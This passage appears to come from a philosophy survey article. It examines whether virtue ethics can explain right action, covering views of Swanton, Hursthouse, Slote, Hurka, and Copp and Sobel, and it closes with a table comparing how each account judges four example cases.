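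Johan Brännmark doubts that a theory clearly counts as virtue ethics if it says virtuous people only help us discover which acts are right. Kawall thinks he overstates this, because Aristotle probably held such a theory and everyone counts Aristotle as a virtue ethicist. But Kawall grants that virtue ethicists would differ from their rivals much less than people usually suppose if they held it.

Timmerman and Cohen argue that it is absurd to say an act is right only because a virtuous person would do it. They imagine a virtuous woman who finds a child drowning in a shallow pond. On this view, they say, her only reason to save the child is that she herself would save it. This doesn't follow, because an explanation can have more than one layer. The woman's reason for acting can be that the child is in danger, while her act's being right consists in the fact that any virtuous person would respond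 this way. Cokelet similarly says that the harm of an assault makes it wrong, although its being wrong consists in a virtuous victim's refusal to accept it.

A critic can still ask what the appeal to a virtuous person adds. If the child's danger is enough to explain why a virtuous person would act, it may also be enough to explain why the act is right.

### Whether a virtuous person's reasons make acts right

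Some virtue ethicists try to answer this by making the virtuous person's reasons part of the theory. Tiberius does this in her reply to Johnson and argues that the result is still virtue ethics.

Bernard Williams noticed that "acting as a generous person would" can mean either acting on the thought that a generous person would do this or acting on the thoughts that generous people actually have. In Simon Keller's example, campers in a hut see a family struggling to put up a tent in bad weather. Arthur invites the family in because they are cold and wet, while Benjamin does so because that is what a generous person would do. Arthur is more generous, although he never thinks about generosity.

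Keller used the example against virtue ethics. If virtue ethicists say that the invitation is right because a virtuous person would make it, they also have to say that people should usually not act on the consideration that makes their acts right. But if they define rightness by the thoughts that virtuous people have, the problem disappears. The invitation is then right because the family is cold and wet, which is also Arthur's reason for making it.

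On this answer, an act with a bad motive can still be right, as long as people are required only to do what a virtuous person's reasons support. Suppose another camper invites the family in only to impress Arthur. The family is just as cold, so the invitation is still right. Likewise, a just prosecutor would act because of the defendant's guilt and the duties of the office, and these remain good reasons to prosecute whatever this prosecutor feels.

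Virtue now seems to explain very little, however. The family would need shelter even if nobody were generous, and Ross or a utilitarian could mention the same need. Timmerman and Cohen make this objection to Swanton, who says that an act is right because reasons connected with the virtues, which she calls "v-reasons", favour it. They trace the explanation of a kind act through four steps:

1. The act is right because it is overall virtuous.
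2. It is overall virtuous because v-reasons favour it.
3. V-reasons favour it because it hits the target of kindness.
4. It hits the target of kindness because it prevents pain.

The last step does not mention virtue. They argue that if Swanton includes this step, her explanation depends on pain rather than virtue, but if she stops at the third step, she does not explain why kindness matters.

Swanton can reply that preventing pain does not always hit the target of kindness. A teacher who gave every essay top marks would spare some students pain without giving them the kindness they needed. To know when pain matters, and how much, we may have to understand what kindness is. Timmerman and Cohen would then ask why one virtue outranks another when the two conflict. If the answer is that one act does more good, then goodness explains the ranking, and if there is no answer, they find the ranking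 arbitrary. They accept that Ross's theory is probably about as incomplete, since he does not rank duties either, and add that an incomplete theory could still be better overall than a complete one.

Virtue may explain more in some of the four cases than in others. It adds little in the rescue case, because the child's danger is reason enough to act. But no fact about people in need settles how many evenings the neighbour who stays out of the charity drive owes them. A virtue ethicist could say that he owes them whatever time a person who cared properly about them, and sensibly about himself, would be unwilling to withhold. Virtue would then help determine his duties, but his actual motive would not decide them. Good people often give more than they owe, though, so we would still need to know which of their gifts they regard as required and why.

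### The argument from parity

Consequentialists also separate right acts from good motives. They can say that the malicious prosecutor does the most good available but has a vicious motive, and hardly anyone thinks their theory loses its unity as a result. In Hurka's version, right acts produce what is good and virtuous people love it, so goodness explains both. If a consequentialist theory can be unified this way, virtue ethicists can argue that separating the two judgments does not by itself make their own theory disunified.

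Hurka compares his view to Shelly Kagan's account of moral rules. Many consequentialists define right rules as those that lead people to right acts, or right acts as those that the right rules prescribe. Kagan judges acts and rules directly. A right act is one that does the most good, and a right rule is one that would do the most good if people accepted it. An act can therefore break a right rule and still be right. The two judgments belong to one theory because both depend on how much good results.

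Hursthouse's theory is more like a chain, in which flourishing determines which traits are virtues, and virtuous people then set the standard for right acts. Swanton's theory is closer to Kagan's. Benevolence aims to relieve need, and a benevolent person also cares about people in need. The man who saves a child to impress its mother does a benevolent act without being benevolent, and we can explain both facts by describing a single virtue.

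This is the best reason to think that virtue ethics can stay unified. But the parallel is not exact, because Hurka can say that pleasure and knowledge are good before he says anything about acts or character. A virtue is a trait of character, so if Swanton explains right acts by the nature of a virtue, she starts with one of the two things she is trying to connect. She also needs to say why relieving need, rather than collecting stamps, is the aim of a virtue. If the answer is that people's needs matter, then her account still has a common root, but that root is what matters, as Hurka thinks, and virtue no longer comes first.

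A virtue ethicist could instead look for the root in flourishing. Hursthouse compares virtue to not smoking. Virtue does not guarantee a good life, and some wicked people do well without it, but she thinks it is the most reliable way to live well. Copp and Sobel object that in a slave-owning society, a privileged person who goes along with slavery may have a long life full of love, enjoyment and achievement, while one who speaks out risks punishment or worse.

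Hursthouse could say that general truths have exceptions. If a government imprisoned people for not smoking, smoking might be good for their health, but not smoking would still be healthier as a rule. Copp and Sobel reply that we can identify non-smokers before studying their health, but if virtues are by definition the traits that help people flourish, we cannot identify virtuous people before checking whether they flourish. Hursthouse has not ruled out that selfishness and caution also usually benefit people. She could insist that the slave owner does not *really* flourish because he lacks virtue. But virtue would then partly explain flourishing, so we would need another way to say why kindness is a virtue and selfishness is not.

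Hursthouse also appeals to human nature. Following Foot, she compares evaluating people with evaluating other social animals, such as wolves. She evaluates a wolf by how well its features serve four ends: its own survival, the continuance of its species, its characteristic pleasures and freedom from pain, and the good of its pack. Copp and Sobel doubt that biology supports this list, because an evolutionary biologist might care only about how well the animal passes on its genes. Hursthouse admits that human beings live in too many ways for nature to determine how we should live. She says our characteristic way of life is a rational one, meaning any way we can rightly see ourselves as having reason to live. Copp and Sobel conclude that she still needs an account of what we have reason to do. If she needs that account before she can say which traits are virtues, then reasons are more basic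 than virtue in her theory.

Slote avoids these problems by basing all moral evaluation on admirable motives. Copp and Sobel think that what is admirable often differs from what duty requires. There would be something appalling about a father who did not care about his children, but caring about them is not especially admirable. Caring about strangers is more admirable, although people usually owe them less.

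It is also hard to derive a verdict on one act from a good pattern of caring. Suppose a woman with the balanced concern that Slote admires can save either her drowning husband or five strangers. She could do either and still balance her concern over the rest of her life, so the ideal does not settle what she should do now. A father whose sick child needs nearly all his time might have to neglect his other child, and Slote would have to call this balanced caring too. These examples count against deriving every duty from the value of a motive, even a very good one.

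Copp and Sobel prefer a less unified view, and do not mind whether it is called virtue ethics. They accept a connection between right acts and what virtuous people would want, but explain virtue by the value of what virtuous people care about. A virtue ethicist who wants to keep the name can say that virtue explains some moral facts, such as which refusals are callous and perhaps how much people owe to charity, without claiming that it explains why anyone should save a drowning child.

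### What each account costs

In the table, "right" means "not wrong", with two exceptions. In 2001, Swanton reserved "right" for the best acts and called other permissible acts "all right". On the motive reading of Hursthouse's formula, an act that is "not right" need not be wrong.

| Account | Prosecutor | Debtor | Rescuer | Neighbour | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and Trianosky | Right | Right | Right | Right but callous | Virtue does not explain rightness |
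| Hurka, consequentialist version | Right if it does the most good | Right if it does the most good | Right | Wrong if joining would do more good | Goodness comes before virtue, and people have few optional choices |
| Slote | Wrong | Probably right | Wrong | Wrong | Some people cannot avoid acting wrongly |
| Doviak | Right unless his malice is worse than dropping the case | Probably right | Right if he has no better motive available | Wrong if joining would show less vice | Enough hatred can cancel a duty |
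| Hursthouse, conduct reading | Right | Right | Right | Right if a virtuous person might decline | Virtuous people may only be good judges of rightness |
| Hursthouse, motive reading | Not right | Not right | Not right | Not right | She needs a separate account of wrong acts |
| Nieswandt and Hlobil | Right | Right | Right, unless good reasoning requires a desire he lacks | Depends on what a flourishing society needs | Flourishing comes before virtue |
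| Swanton (2001) | Right if justice outweighs malice | Right | Right | "All right", or wrong if vicious overall | There is no general way to choose and weigh the relevant virtues |
| Loveless and Cox, judging kinds of act | Right | Right | Right | Right | They have to say what makes a kind of act vicious |
| Cokelet | Right | Right | Right | Right if virtuous people in the others' place would accept it | He has to explain acceptance without relying on permissibility |
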